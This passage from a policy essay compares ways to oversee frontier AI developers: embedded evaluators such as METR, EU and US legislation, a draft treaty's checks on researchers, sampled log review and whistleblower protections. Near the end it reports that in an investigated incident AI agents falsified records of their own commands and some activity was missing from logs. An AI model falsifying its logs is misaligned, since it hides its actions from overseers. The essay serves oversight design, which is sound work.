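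Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger. Since October, six METR employees have had company laptops, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish without approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model design, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field is so small that most qualified evaluators probably know people at the companies they would assess.

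OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### What the law requires

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it would let outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Company documents and the results of official tests |
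| Hungary's proposal | Discussion paper | Models during development and testing |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Safety plans and summaries of risk assessments |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the US Congress | Work inside the companies |
| US disclosure proposal | An advocacy group's framework | How companies use AI to build new models |

The European Commission has the strongest oversight powers in force. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). Documents can explain why a company judged a model safe, which a log of activity on its computers would not. But Martino Lena argues that companies still decide what is relevant and how to describe it, so the AI Office mostly sees the companies' own account.

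Hungary's October paper proposes a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who could work inside AI developers while a model was still in development, assess the risks, and slow or stop the work if necessary, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). The experts would need vetting and security clearance in advance, caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports. The EU has not adopted the proposal. On 1 December Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said voluntary commitments weren't enough and called for an international agreement.

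California relies more on the companies. SB 53 lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives state bodies a role in verifying it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, endorses this approach as a first step. Developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including models the public never sees. Illinois' SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit of large developers.

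In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Government evaluators would avoid the problem of companies paying their own assessors, but it is unclear what officials would do with the secrets they learn.

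A proposal published in October by Americans for Responsible Innovation would require firms to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). These disclosures could show how much of its research a company had automated, which an overseer would struggle to work out by monitoring individual machines. Someone would have to check the disclosures, as with any self-report.

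### Watching researchers instead of machines

Of all these plans, only MIRI's draft treaty looks directly for forbidden research, and no government has adopted it. Its international body could use three kinds of check:

- interviews with people who have worked on restricted topics, or who now work on related ones
- monitoring of those people's employment and whereabouts
- auditors stationed in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies

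Each country would also have an agency that explained the rules to researchers, punished violations and gave people a secure way to report a forbidden discovery they had made by accident.

These checks could reveal that a leading researcher has resigned, moved abroad and stopped publishing, which monitoring software on their old work laptop would not detect. The number of people to follow might be small. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, estimated in a 2025 interview that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of computing power to build a frontier model.

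The checks are also intrusive, in some ways more so than software. A workstation monitor stops at the end of the working day and when the employee changes jobs. Tracking someone's whereabouts covers their private life, and under the draft it could continue after they had left AI, for example to teach school mathematics.

### People compared with software

Monitoring software can record thousands of machines all day, while people can look at only a sample. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of the METR arrangement, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, they had to examine about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Their planned two days on site became six, and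 they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. But people can notice things that never reach a monitored machine, such as a whiteboard, a meeting or a colleague's remark about a second laptop.

People are much better than monitoring software at interpretation. An evaluator who sees a strange change to training code can ask the engineer and a colleague what it was for and compare their answers. In the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators asked how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them and requested more transcripts, whereas a program would have analysed only what it received.

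A company can reconfigure monitoring software that runs on its own machines, and it can also influence evaluators. An evaluator who hopes for future work, or who has lunch with the same engineers every day, may soften a report. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and restricting which jobs they can take afterwards. US law already places a one-year ban on some senior bank examiners taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With rotation, however, each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

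Evaluators who use company laptops that stay in the building don't create a central store of data for hackers to steal. But they remember what they learn, which can include a training method if it is short enough, and they may overhear things unrelated to their work. A court could also order a company to hand over their written reports, as a US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Employees might react to evaluators much as they would to monitoring software, by censoring themselves or moving sensitive conversations somewhere the evaluators can't see.

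Cost probably doesn't decide between evaluators and monitoring software. Six evaluators at $150,000 each, the salary assumed earlier for analysts, would cost $900,000 a year per company, compared with $1.3 million to $5.5 million a year for software on 5,000 workstations with an AI filter. But evaluators have other expenses, and the AI analysis for the Hugging Face investigation alone cost about $400,000. Qualified people are harder to find than the money, and evaluators sent to one company can't test models elsewhere.

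### A modest log that people review

An overseer could combine the two by using software only for recording. The company would send the evaluators hashes of new entries in its code repository, job scheduler and coding agents' logs, but no keystrokes or screenshots. The evaluators would then choose entries at random, read them on the company's premises and ask the people responsible to explain them.

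A team of six has about 3,100 working hours in a quarter. If each check takes an hour, the 300 checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation when 1% of entries contain one would take about a tenth of that time. If only 0.1% of entries contain one, the team would need 3,000 checks, which would take nearly all of it. Both figures assume that the evaluators recognise a violation when they see one. An AI filter could direct them to suspicious entries, but some checks would have to stay random in case the filter consistently missed some kinds of violation.

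The evaluators would also have to test the log itself. In the Hugging Face investigation, about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and agents used techniques for falsifying records of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. An evaluator could run harmless test jobs from different parts of the company and check that each one appeared in the log correctly. Evaluators could also look for gaps by comparing the list of jobs with the chips' electricity use.

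This design would probably catch a company-wide project better than either method alone, and it would collect far less about employees than full workstation monitoring. It would still miss an idea worked out on a personal laptop. Its legal position would depend partly on whether companies could object before anyone opened the records.

### What whistleblowers add

A whistleblower can report work that no log contains and explain what it was for. Embedded evaluators might make this easier. Charnock and colleagues note that staff may informally tell on-site reviewers things they haven't raised with management. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators' contracts to preserve any whistleblowing rights, so that a confidentiality clause doesn't stop an evaluator from reporting a serious finding.

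Protection from retaliation matters because an employee who reports a company risks their career and their shares in it, while the public gets most of the benefit. SB 53 protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks, but most researchers who might witness a secret project don't work in safety. In June OpenAI called for whistleblower protections as part of a binding national framework, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

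The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person has a 2% chance of reporting it in a year and they decide independently, the chance of a report that year is 64% with 50 people, 18% with ten and 6% with three. The true figures could be lower, because a company would choose people it trusted. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful against large secret training runs.
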